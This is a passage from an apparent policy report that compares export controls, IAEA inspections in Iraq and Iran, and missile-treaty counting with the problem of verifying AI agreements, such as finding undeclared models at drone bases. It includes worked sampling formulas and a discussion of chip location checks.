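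It is less clear whether the government had to raise the limits so early. A government-commissioned Stanford University study concluded in 1995 that nobody could control computers below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS. GAO objected that the study gave no empirical evidence for this, and that the countries of concern could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. Computer companies had also lobbied hard for higher limits. But the study was right about the trend. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment* includes a 1999 statement by the department that companies planned to sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS within months.

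Buyers could also make a permitted computer more powerful by linking it to others, as India did, or by adding processors. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America* describes an IBM computer in India that ran at 1.4 billion operations a second when installed in 1994. IBM upgraded it to 5.8 billion by June 1997, apparently without the licence it needed.

Raising a limit could remove a safeguard at once. American officials had rejected the sale of a supercomputer to a secret Israeli military site that they could not enter. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, the sale became possible when computers below 7,000 MTOPS stopped needing a security plan, even though officials still could not enter the site. An AI agreement that limited the memory of a drone's computer would probably face the same pressure to raise its limit as standard boards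 exceeded it.

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new measure and removed its separate section of rules on high-performance computers (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). But it kept the safeguard plans, which were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile.

### American checks today

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a licence decision. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of these checks. There were 11 such officers in 2025, according to a bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, so each did nearly 150 checks on average, often across several countries.

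For 2022 and 2023, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 676 checks that mainly concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 80 per cent favourable, 6 per cent unfavourable and 14 per cent unverified. These figures do not measure how common diversion was, because analysts picked shipments that looked risky and used different methods to pick them. For instance, one searched records from the past 12 months, while another went back five years.

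A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. In the 2024 fiscal year BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports for a post-shipment check, or about one in 10,000. That total includes many exports that nobody would want to inspect, so the low rate is easier to excuse than BIS's handling of the checks it did select. BIS managers learned from the auditors that, of 642 checks selected over five years, officials had never carried out 23 and had left another 76 open past their deadlines, half of those for more than a year.

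When a buyer refuses a visit, BIS can add it to the Unverified List, which makes exporting to it harder. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, a foreign government that blocks a check has 60 days to allow it before BIS starts adding the buyer to that list. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List, where it needs a licence that BIS will usually deny. The number of post-shipment checks selected for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in the 2022 fiscal year to 238 the next. The threat of losing supplies may have made visits easier to arrange, though the end of China's pandemic restrictions may also explain part of the increase.

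### AI chips that report their location

AI chips are easier to smuggle than early supercomputers were, because companies make them in enormous numbers and a few fit in a suitcase. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through intermediaries in South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. A post-shipment check establishes only where the goods are at the time, so an inspector who visited the intermediary before any onward shipment might have found every server in place.

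One proposed remedy is for the chip itself to help show where it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making exporters of advanced chips include some means of verifying location. A common design works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

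d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, t is the time from request to reply, and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

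The method is cheap and could cover every chip continuously, whereas 11 officers can visit very few. But it depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could install it in a computer in Singapore and use the chip elsewhere. A chip disconnected from the internet can't respond, and governments would have to decide how long to let a chip go without responding.

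The buyer's government may also object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. American lawmakers were then calling for chips to have tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. As with India's first Cray, the buyer may see foreign control in a condition that the seller considers a reasonable safeguard.

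A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A company in China can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips would correctly report that they were in Malaysia. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of certain advanced chips to China case by case, with licence conditions that included screening customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Such conditions resemble the old rules on who could use a supercomputer, and officials would have the same difficulty enforcing them. To learn what customers were computing, officials would need to check the work done in the data centre.

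### Licences for model weights

The United States already controls some software exports. In July 2025 BIS fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exporting chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations that BIS said were critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons. BIS enforced the rule by punishing the exporter rather than recovering the software.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended such controls to AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that the rule would have stifled the AI industry and alienated allies. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a law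 firm update, reports that the Commerce Department planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

The rule was therefore never tested. Its threshold would probably have become outdated as the MTOPS limits did, though for a different reason. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would have missed more and more models that the government wanted to control.

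The exemption for published models would have been a serious gap for the drone's rival, because anyone can download such a model, and a general-purpose one may be good enough for an operator's laptop.

China has restricted exports of some AI technologies since August 2020, when it added technologies such as personalised recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of controlled technologies. Companies need a licence to transfer a restricted technology abroad, whether through trade, investment or cooperation.

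### Checking a file after delivery

Suppose a company exported a restricted model and an officer visited the buyer with the 1999 checklist for supercomputers. The officer could compare the model file's hash with the exporter's instead of checking a serial number. A match would prove that the buyer still had the file, but the army could also have a copy, whereas a supercomputer found at the buyer's site could not also be somewhere else.

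A match also would not reveal whether the buyer had fine-tuned a copy. The officer could also read the usage logs, which might show that employees had used the model for forbidden work on the buyer's own servers, but a copy running elsewhere would leave no entry in them.

The exporter would also have less leverage. The first Crays needed long-term support from the manufacturer, whereas a weights file needs no spare parts. An exporter could threaten to withhold the next version, but a buyer happy with the current one could ignore the threat. So an end-use check on weights could catch a careless buyer, or one whose own staff reported the misuse, but would be very unlikely to catch one who had planned the cheating before the visit.

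### Selling access instead of the file

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers is in a much stronger position, because it can record each request and answer, refuse forbidden work and close an account. This gives it most of what the supercomputer plans were meant to provide, without a visit or the consent of the buyer's government. The logs may also be more informative, because people often tell an AI model in plain words what they want, whereas an inspector reading a supercomputer's log had to work out what a program was for.

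The supercomputer rules distinguished between running a program and sending data to one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's standard plan, remote users needed permission to create, load or run programs, but not to enter transactions into an approved program, such as a bank's. This made sense for a program with one use, but a person can have a general-purpose model write code or plan an attack just by typing requests, so a provider would have to judge the requests themselves.

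A determined customer can get around this. It can open accounts through front companies, much as chip smugglers buy through intermediaries, or split a military task into questions that each seem innocent. It can also use a model's answers to train its own model, which the provider cannot see or switch off. The provider would also have to read its customers' requests closely, which many lawful customers would resent.

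If the declared drone's operator used a general-purpose model through a provider during an attack, the provider might find requests to interpret orders or choose targets in its logs, and the rival would not need to enter the base. But a foreign provider would first have to know that the account belonged to the operator, and its government would have to agree to share the findings. An armed force that expected jamming in wartime would also have good military reasons to keep its own copy of the weights rather than depend on a distant server, especially one that a foreign company could turn off.

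## Dual-use equipment and activities: the nuclear inspectors' record

Proposals for an international AI agency often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model because its inspectors have monitored a dual-use technology for decades. Most of that work is accounting for uranium and plutonium. The inspectors have much weaker powers over the machine tools, detonators, cameras and computer programs that a bomb project also needs. An AI model has more in common with these items than with plutonium, so the agency's attempts to judge such items in Iraq and Iran are the more useful precedent.

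### What the agency may inspect

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Until inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, many governments believed that the agency only had to account for what a state declared. Over the next two years, the agency's Board of Governors confirmed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material, according to *IAEA Safeguards* (2019), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

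Different rules apply to equipment, depending on whether it has a use outside the nuclear industry.

| | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear material** | Enriched uranium | The state declares it and the IAEA inspects it |
| **Equipment specially designed for nuclear use** | Gas centrifuges | States with an Additional Protocol report exports to the IAEA |
| **Dual-use items** | Machine tools, high-speed cameras, some software | Supplier governments license exports |

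The Additional Protocol is an optional supplement to a safeguards agreement, and 128 states had one in force by March 2019. A state with a protocol must tell the IAEA where it makes certain nuclear equipment. Every three months, it must report its exports of listed equipment and where each buyer intends to use the equipment. The agency can ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. The lists date from the 1990s. The IAEA's Board can update them without renegotiating any state's protocol, but VCDNP found that it had never done so by 2019. Supplier governments had revised their own list many times by then.

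In 2006, IAEA staff pointed out a larger gap. The agency had no routine way to learn where much of the sensitive equipment made inside a state was, or how the state was using it, so it could not rule out secret use. The staff suggested longer lists, but the governments considering this could not agree. Iran led the resistance, and the misuse of intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had made other states suspicious of anyone proposing stronger inspections.

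Those lists do not cover dual-use items. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, has published a separate list of them since 1992, and that list includes software. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and checks the buyer much as the United States checked buyers of supercomputers. A country that makes its own machine tools needs no licence, and normally does not have to tell the IAEA about them.

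Inspectors can sometimes look beyond declared material. The Additional Protocol gives them "complementary access" to other places to check that a state has no undeclared material or to resolve a contradiction in its reports. They must usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough at a site they are already inspecting, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The agency can also request a special inspection if a state's information is inadequate, but it has rarely done so. North Korea refused one in 1993.

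All these powers are tied to nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, as saying in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". Weaponization here means turning nuclear material into a usable bomb. Inspectors may ask to enter a building that contains no nuclear material, but member states disagree about how far this right extends. The Board is more likely to back a special inspection if the building is closely connected to nuclear material.

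### Iraq: exceptional powers

Iraq had to accept much more after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran those for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Inspectors had the right to enter any site, read any record and question officials.

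The inspectors needed these powers. In June 1991 they photographed lorries leaving a military site with equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop the inspectors. That September another team found plans for a nuclear bomb in a Baghdad office building. When the team refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi guards kept them in the car park for four days.

The longer task was to watch factories that Iraq was allowed to keep. David Kay, who led the team in the car park, explained in an article republished by Middle East Transparent that machine tools that make centrifuge parts are also "perfectly usable" for making missiles and other conventional weapons. Inspectors therefore listed and tagged such machines, then returned to check whether they were still there and what they were making. They also went through purchase records and searched computers. From 1996,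 governments had to notify the UN of dual-use exports to Iraq, so inspectors knew which new machines to look for.

Sellström's *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* describes how the UN continued this approach at dual-use sites with cameras, sensors, regular samples and unannounced visits. Sellström worked on Iraq's chemical and biological programmes, which posed much the same problem because a vaccine plant can also grow anthrax.

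By 1998 the IAEA had dismantled the Iraqi nuclear programme it knew about and saw no sign that Iraq could still produce a useful amount of weapons material. Inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had since carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived weapons programme.

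Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, a dual-use item. American officials believed the tubes were for centrifuges, while Iraq maintained that they were for artillery rockets. Measuring the tubes could not settle the matter, because tubes made for rockets might be adapted for centrifuges. The inspectors instead examined the rocket designs, purchase records and minutes of the committees that had set the specifications, and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. After the invasion in March 2003, American investigators found no stocks of banned weapons, and a US commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons.

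The inspectors were right about Iraq, but they could not have proved it. Sellström writes that UNSCOM could never guarantee that Iraq had fully disarmed, even though Iraq's declaration had grown from three pages to more than ten thousand. A handful of missiles filled with nerve agent would have seriously threatened Iraq's neighbours, and inspectors could not search a whole country for something so small. They could show that particular machines at known sites were doing permitted work, which made a large secret programme less likely.

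The tags were also useful only while inspectors could return. In October 2004 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed whole buildings missing from Iraqi sites, along with the precision machines inside, some of which it had tagged. The agency did not know where the machines had gone.

### Iran's detonators and computer models

The IAEA had to judge Iran's dual-use work without the powers it had in Iraq. It became concerned in 2002 that military organisations in Iran were doing secret nuclear work, and in November 2011 it set out its evidence in 12 areas. Much of the evidence came from other governments, and Iran disputed the authenticity of some of it. In July 2015 Iran agreed to answer the agency's questions by the autumn. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) followed that December.

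Iran had developed exploding bridgewire detonators, in which a powerful electric pulse vaporises a thin wire, setting off the explosive around it. They are safer and much more precise than ordinary detonators. In an implosion bomb, many explosive charges must go off at almost the same time to squeeze the nuclear core evenly. Iran could fire several of these detonators within a millionth of a second of each other.

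Iran offered two innocent reasons for developing the detonators. It said its defence ministry had wanted to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. It listed five such accidents, but inspectors found that the dates did not fit and that the accidents had nothing to do with the detonator programme. A second list of six had the right dates, though at least one accident did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also said its oil industry needed the detonators to cut pipes deep underground. The inspectors accepted that oil companies use them this way, but Iran dated this need to about 2007, after it had developed the detonators in 2002 and 2003.

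The agency concluded that the detonators had features relevant to a nuclear weapon but also a growing number of civil and conventional military uses. It reached a similar view of Iran's multipoint initiation systems, which set off an explosive charge at many places at once, although it knew of only a few other uses for them. Iran acknowledged that a foreign expert on this technology had worked in the country from 1996 to 2001, but said he had been helping it make tiny diamonds with explosives. The expert had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme.

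The agency was firmer about computer modelling. Governments had given it information about Iranian calculations for arrangements of components found only in implosion bombs. The agency compared this with papers that Iranian scientists had published openly, and noticed matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions and other values. Iran explained that the published papers on neutrons came from one person's doctoral research, and showed inspectors the thesis. It denied ever modelling a nuclear explosive, and refused to discuss its modelling of high explosives because it said this was conventional military work.

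The IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. It could reach a firmer conclusion about the modelling than about the detonators, which oil companies also buy, partly because some of the modelled configurations had no other known purpose. The finding is weakened by the fact that outsiders cannot examine most of the material behind it.

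Inspectors could look for physical traces at Parchin, an Iranian military complex. Satellite images indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000, and other information suggested that it could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. The IAEA asked for access in February 2012. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping away soil. When the IAEA's director general went inside in September 2015, the cylinder was gone. Iran maintained that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples contained no trace of them. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that the building work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

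The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and the agency had no credible sign of such activities after 2009. The agency took 13 years to reach this judgment, which came at least six years after the work had stopped. The Board then closed its investigation. Iran Watch complained in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that the agency had merely repeated its 2011 evidence on most of the 12 issues. The agency had indeed received nothing new in several areas.

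### Section T and the procurement channel

In July 2015 Iran and six world powers also concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its Section T covered the kind of work that the IAEA had struggled to investigate. Iran promised not to work on neutron sources driven by explosives, or to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Section T also banned multipoint detonation systems suitable for such devices, and the high-speed and X-ray cameras that record explosions, unless the deal's Joint Commission approved them for non-nuclear purposes and they were subject to monitoring, but it made no such exception for the computer models.

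The deal also created a channel for buying nuclear and dual-use goods, with rules set out in *JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A government that wanted to approve a sale had to describe the goods, their purpose and where Iran would use them, and provide a certificate signed by an Iranian authority. A working group of the parties, including Iran, had 30 working days to consider the proposal, which then needed the Security Council's approval. After delivery, Iran had to let the IAEA visit the places where it used specially designed nuclear goods. Even this unusually intrusive deal left checks on dual-use goods to the exporting state, which Iran had to admit and which the Joint Commission could send experts to help.

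By 2017 the parties were arguing about who could verify Section T, because it did not mention the IAEA. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the subject was outside the agency's competence, according to Iran News Daily's *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA's Section T*. Western governments and the IAEA disagreed, but the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, admitted that "our tools are limited". In a Reuters interview carried by Business Recorder, Amano said Iran had agreed to make declarations or give access in other sections, but not in Section T.

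In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Albright and Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, proposed that the agency treat the section like any other inspection job (2017). Iran would declare all its relevant equipment and activities, and inspectors would visit the sites routinely without having to accuse anyone. The relevant equipment included two Russian-made high-speed cameras that Iran had bought through a German broker. If Iran was still using them, it needed the Joint Commission's approval, but Albright and Heinonen found no public sign that it had asked.

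In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, Blanc (2017) replied that the agency already had the authority it needed. The Security Council had asked it to monitor all of Iran's nuclear-related commitments under the deal, and it could demand access to any suspicious site, civilian or military. The agency reportedly believed its normal powers covered 90 to 95 per cent of the work. Blanc expected any Iranian declaration to be misleading and thought intelligence would be more reliable. Blanc also opposed a precise list of forbidden equipment because it might in effect allow Iran to use anything just below the limits.

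Blanc had the better legal argument, since the Security Council's request made no exception for Section T. But a right to enter any building is of little use for finding a computer model unless inspectors know which building and computer to search. Routine visits would have helped with the cameras, which are physical objects with serial numbers. Neither side explained how inspectors would find a hidden program. Heinonen had already called such items "extremely difficult to verify", in comments reported by The Algemeiner, because they had no easily spotted signature.

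In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2024) argued that Iran was probably violating the modelling ban. It cited many published scientific papers, which it interpreted as weapons work dispersed among universities under academic cover, as well as the use of supercomputers and the involvement of new departments. The papers show that Iranian scientists had relevant skills. They are weaker evidence of a weapons project, because scientists also study neutrons and explosions for other reasons. In its 2015 assessment, the IAEA did not find that there was such a project after 2009.

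### What remains of the Iran deal

The JCPOA is no longer effectively in force. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, and in June 2022 the IAEA removed its remaining JCPOA cameras at Iran's request. The agency reported in June 2026 that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not reconstruct the missing record, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions resolutions.

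Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly disclosed enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks began, and had to cancel. They still do not know exactly where the plant is. The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since, and after a second war began on 28 February 2026 it stopped almost all its other inspections in Iran, though it did inspect the Bushehr power station in September 2026.

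The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. Inspectors should normally check the stock every month, and the agency's last figure was 440.9 kilograms. In November 2026 Iran refused to discuss new inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and demanded that the IAEA keep its data confidential. A few days later the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

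If inspectors cannot check hundreds of kilograms of uranium, they have very little chance of checking compliance with a ban on computer models. A state may also fear that an inspection will help an enemy choose targets, and this fear would be at least as strong for an inspection of a drone base.

### How weak evidence adds up

In both countries, inspectors seldom learned much from a dual-use item by itself. They asked who had ordered it, whether the dates fitted the official explanation, who had worked on it and what else those people had done. In its Iran investigation, the IAEA combined purchase records, documents from other governments, published papers, interviews, visits to workshops, satellite images and samples. In 2011 it judged its information credible overall because independent sources agreed on the technical details, the people and the dates.

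A simple formula shows why this works. Suppose an inspector starts with some odds that a secret programme exists. Each new piece of evidence changes them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the programme existed than if it did not:

new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × …

Each L is the likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inspector starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the programme exists, a probability of 10 per cent. Four pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not, would multiply the odds by 81, giving 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. One piece alone would not be convincing, because it would raise the probability only to 25 per cent.

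The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If all four reports come from the same informant, they may be no stronger evidence than one report, and the probability should stay near 25 per cent. According to Sellström, Western intelligence services had lost their objectivity before the invasion of Iraq and supplied inspectors with endless stories of violations. Such stories can seem to confirm one another when they share a source or an assumption. The inspectors' own purchase records and site visits were valuable partly because they did not depend on those services.

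Inspectors also have to weigh concealment. Iran's rebuilding at Parchin made its account less believable, but it also destroyed any evidence the building might have held. A government might hide a conventional weapon from inspectors too, so concealment is weaker evidence of a nuclear programme than it first seems.

### Looking for an undeclared general-purpose model

If a drone operator uses an undeclared general-purpose model, how much the same method could reveal about the operator depends mainly on how it obtained the model.

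| Trace | Trains a large model itself | Fine-tunes a published model | Downloads a model and uses it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | A large specialist team | A few engineers | Perhaps one technician |
| **Chips** | Thousands of AI chips | A few chips | Only the computer that runs it |
| **Power** | Enough for a data centre | Little | Nothing unusual |
| **Data contracts** | Very large collections | Possibly military reports or images | None |
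| **Use by the armed forces** | Instructions, drills, messages | Instructions, drills, messages | Instructions, drills, messages |

A state that trains its own large model leaves much the same kind of evidence as Iran did. It buys equipment, hires specialists whose careers others can follow, and signs contracts with companies that supply or label data. Some of its staff may have published research, which analysts could compare with leaked documents, as the IAEA did. A rival would still have to distinguish this evidence from signs of ordinary commercial AI work, which uses the same chips and kinds of specialists.

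Few organisations need to fire several detonators within a millionth of a second of each other, so a rival learns much more from discovering that a defence ministry can do this than from discovering that it has hired AI engineers. The ministry would probably hire them for its declared recognition model anyway, so the likelihood ratio for the hiring is close to one. Even many pieces of evidence with ratios close to one would barely change the odds.

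Fine-tuning leaves fewer traces, but they may be more revealing. A contract to turn thousands of past attack orders into training examples would be hard to explain if the only declared model recognises vehicles. But the armed forces could avoid such a contract by having their own officers prepare the data.

An operator who downloads a model leaves almost no evidence of production, because another organisation, perhaps in another country, trained and published it. The operator can download a small model in minutes or copy it from an acquaintance. Even a record of the download would prove little, since many people download such models for innocent reasons.

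The rival would then have to look for evidence of use. The strongest evidence would be software that passes drone images or orders to the general model and sends its answers back to the crew. Instructions for the crew, drills, messages complaining about the model's advice, or a defector who had worked with the model would also be informative. An intercepted attack plan might be written in a style typical of a known model, but an officer could have drafted it with an ordinary AI office assistant. An operator who only typed questions into a laptop might leave none of the other evidence outside that laptop.

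The drone's owner could also withhold evidence to protect military secrets, as in a challenge inspection. Iran did this with some of its modelling, but the drone's owner could do it with everything because all of the drone's work is military.

Section T contains one rule that could be useful for AI. It banned dual-use detonation systems unless the Joint Commission had approved them, so inspectors did not have to prove what a system was for. An AI agreement could likewise ban general-purpose models from drone units unless a joint body had approved a particular model for a particular job, such as translating maintenance manuals. An inspector who found an unapproved model would then have found a violation, and would not have to prove that anyone had used it to plan an attack. The parties would first have to agree on which models count as general-purpose, and an operator could get around a precise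 definition by choosing a model just outside it, a drawback Blanc also saw in precise equipment lists. The rule also would not help inspectors find hidden models.

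## Counting, sampling and sealing things that can be copied and changed

If an agreement banned unapproved models, inspectors would still have to find them. Missile inspectors had a similar job, because an undeclared mobile missile could be hidden in a forest or a shed. Their main method was to keep a strict count of declared missiles. If every declared missile had a number and a known location, any missile without them was a violation, and nobody had to prove what it was for.

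### From the factory gate to the scrapyard

According to the Congressional Research Service, before START American satellites watched Soviet missile plants only some of the time, and analysts found it hard to tell vehicles carrying missiles from other traffic. The INF Treaty put a permanent American team outside the assembly plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and a Soviet team outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The teams kept watch day and night and could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk the Americans could also X-ray part of a closed canister, because the plant made a permitted missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20.

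The INF Treaty's thirteen years of inspections ended in 2001, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START until December 2009. START required gate monitoring only at plants that assembled mobile missiles, and the United States had never fielded a mobile missile. To persuade the Soviet Union to accept the rule, the United States classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, which let Soviet inspectors monitor the gate of an American plant in return.

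The two countries listed the serial number of every mobile missile in a shared database. They had to announce each transfer of a mobile launcher and its missile at least 24 hours before departure, and report its arrival within 48 hours. They could announce an exercise up to 18 hours after the missiles had dispersed, but inspectors could then check the serial numbers of those that came back. Each country destroyed its retired missiles by an agreed method, and the other could confirm the result. Under the INF Treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, mostly by burning, crushing or blowing them up while inspectors watched.

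Mayhew and colleagues call this the lifecycle principle. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that the principle could not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide extra missiles. But if the Soviets brought a hidden missile to a declared base for maintenance or deployment, an inspector might find that its number was not on the list.

New START dropped gate monitoring and instead required 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory. It also extended serial numbering to submarine missiles, missiles in silos and heavy bombers. Critics pointed out that Russia supplied its own numbers, so the United States could not rule out two missiles sharing one. A hidden missile could then pass as the declared missile with the same number, as long as inspectors never saw both. American officials were not very worried, partly because Russia was adding only six or seven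 missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s.

All these practices depend on an object being in one place at a time and having to pass through a gate to get anywhere else, but a model can be in several places at once and can be copied to new ones without passing through a gate.

| Practice | Why it works for a missile | Why it fails for a model file |
|---|---|---|
| **Serial numbers** | Two missiles are separate objects | Exact copies have identical contents |
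| **Gate monitoring** | Every new missile leaves a factory | Any computer with the file can make another |
| **Movement notices** | A missile that arrives has left somewhere else | Sending a file leaves the original in place |
| **Witnessed elimination** | The destroyed missile is gone | Deleting one copy leaves the others |

The critics' worry about duplicate serial numbers therefore applies to every model file. The owner could give each drone its own version of the model by altering a few unimportant weights, so that a copy found on an undeclared computer could be traced to a particular drone. But the owner would still have the unmarked original and could copy that instead.

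### How many items to check

Nuclear inspectors also have to count things in bulk. A store may hold thousands of containers, and measuring all of them would take too long, so inspectors measure a random sample. A 1982 IAEA manual gives the sample size, which in slightly simpler notation is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

- N is the number of items in the store.
- n is the number that inspectors check.
- β is the chance they accept of missing the violation, often 0.05.
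- d is the number of items that someone would have to empty or falsify to obtain the amount that matters.

The manual expresses 1/d as x/M, where x is the average amount of material in an item and M is the amount whose loss the inspectors want to detect. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, uses the number of defective items directly, as this section does.

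If inspectors check n of N items, each falsified item has a 1 − n/N chance of escaping detection, and the probability that all d falsified items escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a store holds 10,000 containers of highly enriched uranium, each with 0.25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, puts it at 25 kilograms for this material, so a thief would have to empty 100 containers. With N at 10,000, d at 100 and β at 0.05, the formula gives a sample of about 295 containers. If 100 containers have been emptied, inspectors who check this 3 per cent of the store have a 95 per cent chance of finding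 at least one of them.

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. A thief gains nothing by taking a little from each of several groups of items. The IAEA manual works through three ways of dividing a theft among seven groups in a plant. The chance of missing the theft in any one group can be high, but the chance of missing it in every group is below 5 per cent in all three cases.

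Suppose instead that the 10,000 items are computers at the drone force's bases, and the violation is one hidden copy of a general-purpose model on any of them. Then d is 1, and inspectors must check 9,500 computers for the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. If each check took an hour, ten inspectors could finish the uranium sample in four working days but would need about five and a half months for the computers.

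| Computers that must hold the model for the violation to matter | Computers to check out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | about 7,760 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 100 | about 295 |
| 1,000 | about 30 |

### What the comparison leaves out

The uranium inspector checks whether anything is missing from a container whose proper contents are known, while the computer inspector looks for something extra among files that the owner may want to keep secret. Applying the same formula to both tasks overstates the effectiveness of the computer inspection in several ways.

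It assumes that the list of 10,000 computers is complete. A laptop missing from the list can't be sampled, however large the sample is.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who checks the right item will notice the problem. Lu and colleagues adjust for imprecise instruments by enlarging the sample. If inspectors recognised an emptied container only nine times in ten, they would need to check about 328 containers instead of 295. But at the same recognition rate, even checking all 10,000 computers would give them only a 90 per cent chance of finding a single hidden copy of a model.

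Finally, the items have to stay in place during the inspection. Inspectors checking 500 computers a day would need 19 days to check 9,500, and the owner could move the hidden copy in a few seconds to a computer they had already checked. Nuclear inspectors prevent similar moves by sealing containers after measuring them.

The comparison may be too harsh on the computer inspection because it treats all computers alike. Many office computers could not run a large model at a useful speed, so inspectors could concentrate on those that could. The IAEA makes a similar simplification in its sampling plans, assuming that every item in a group originally holds the same mass (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*).

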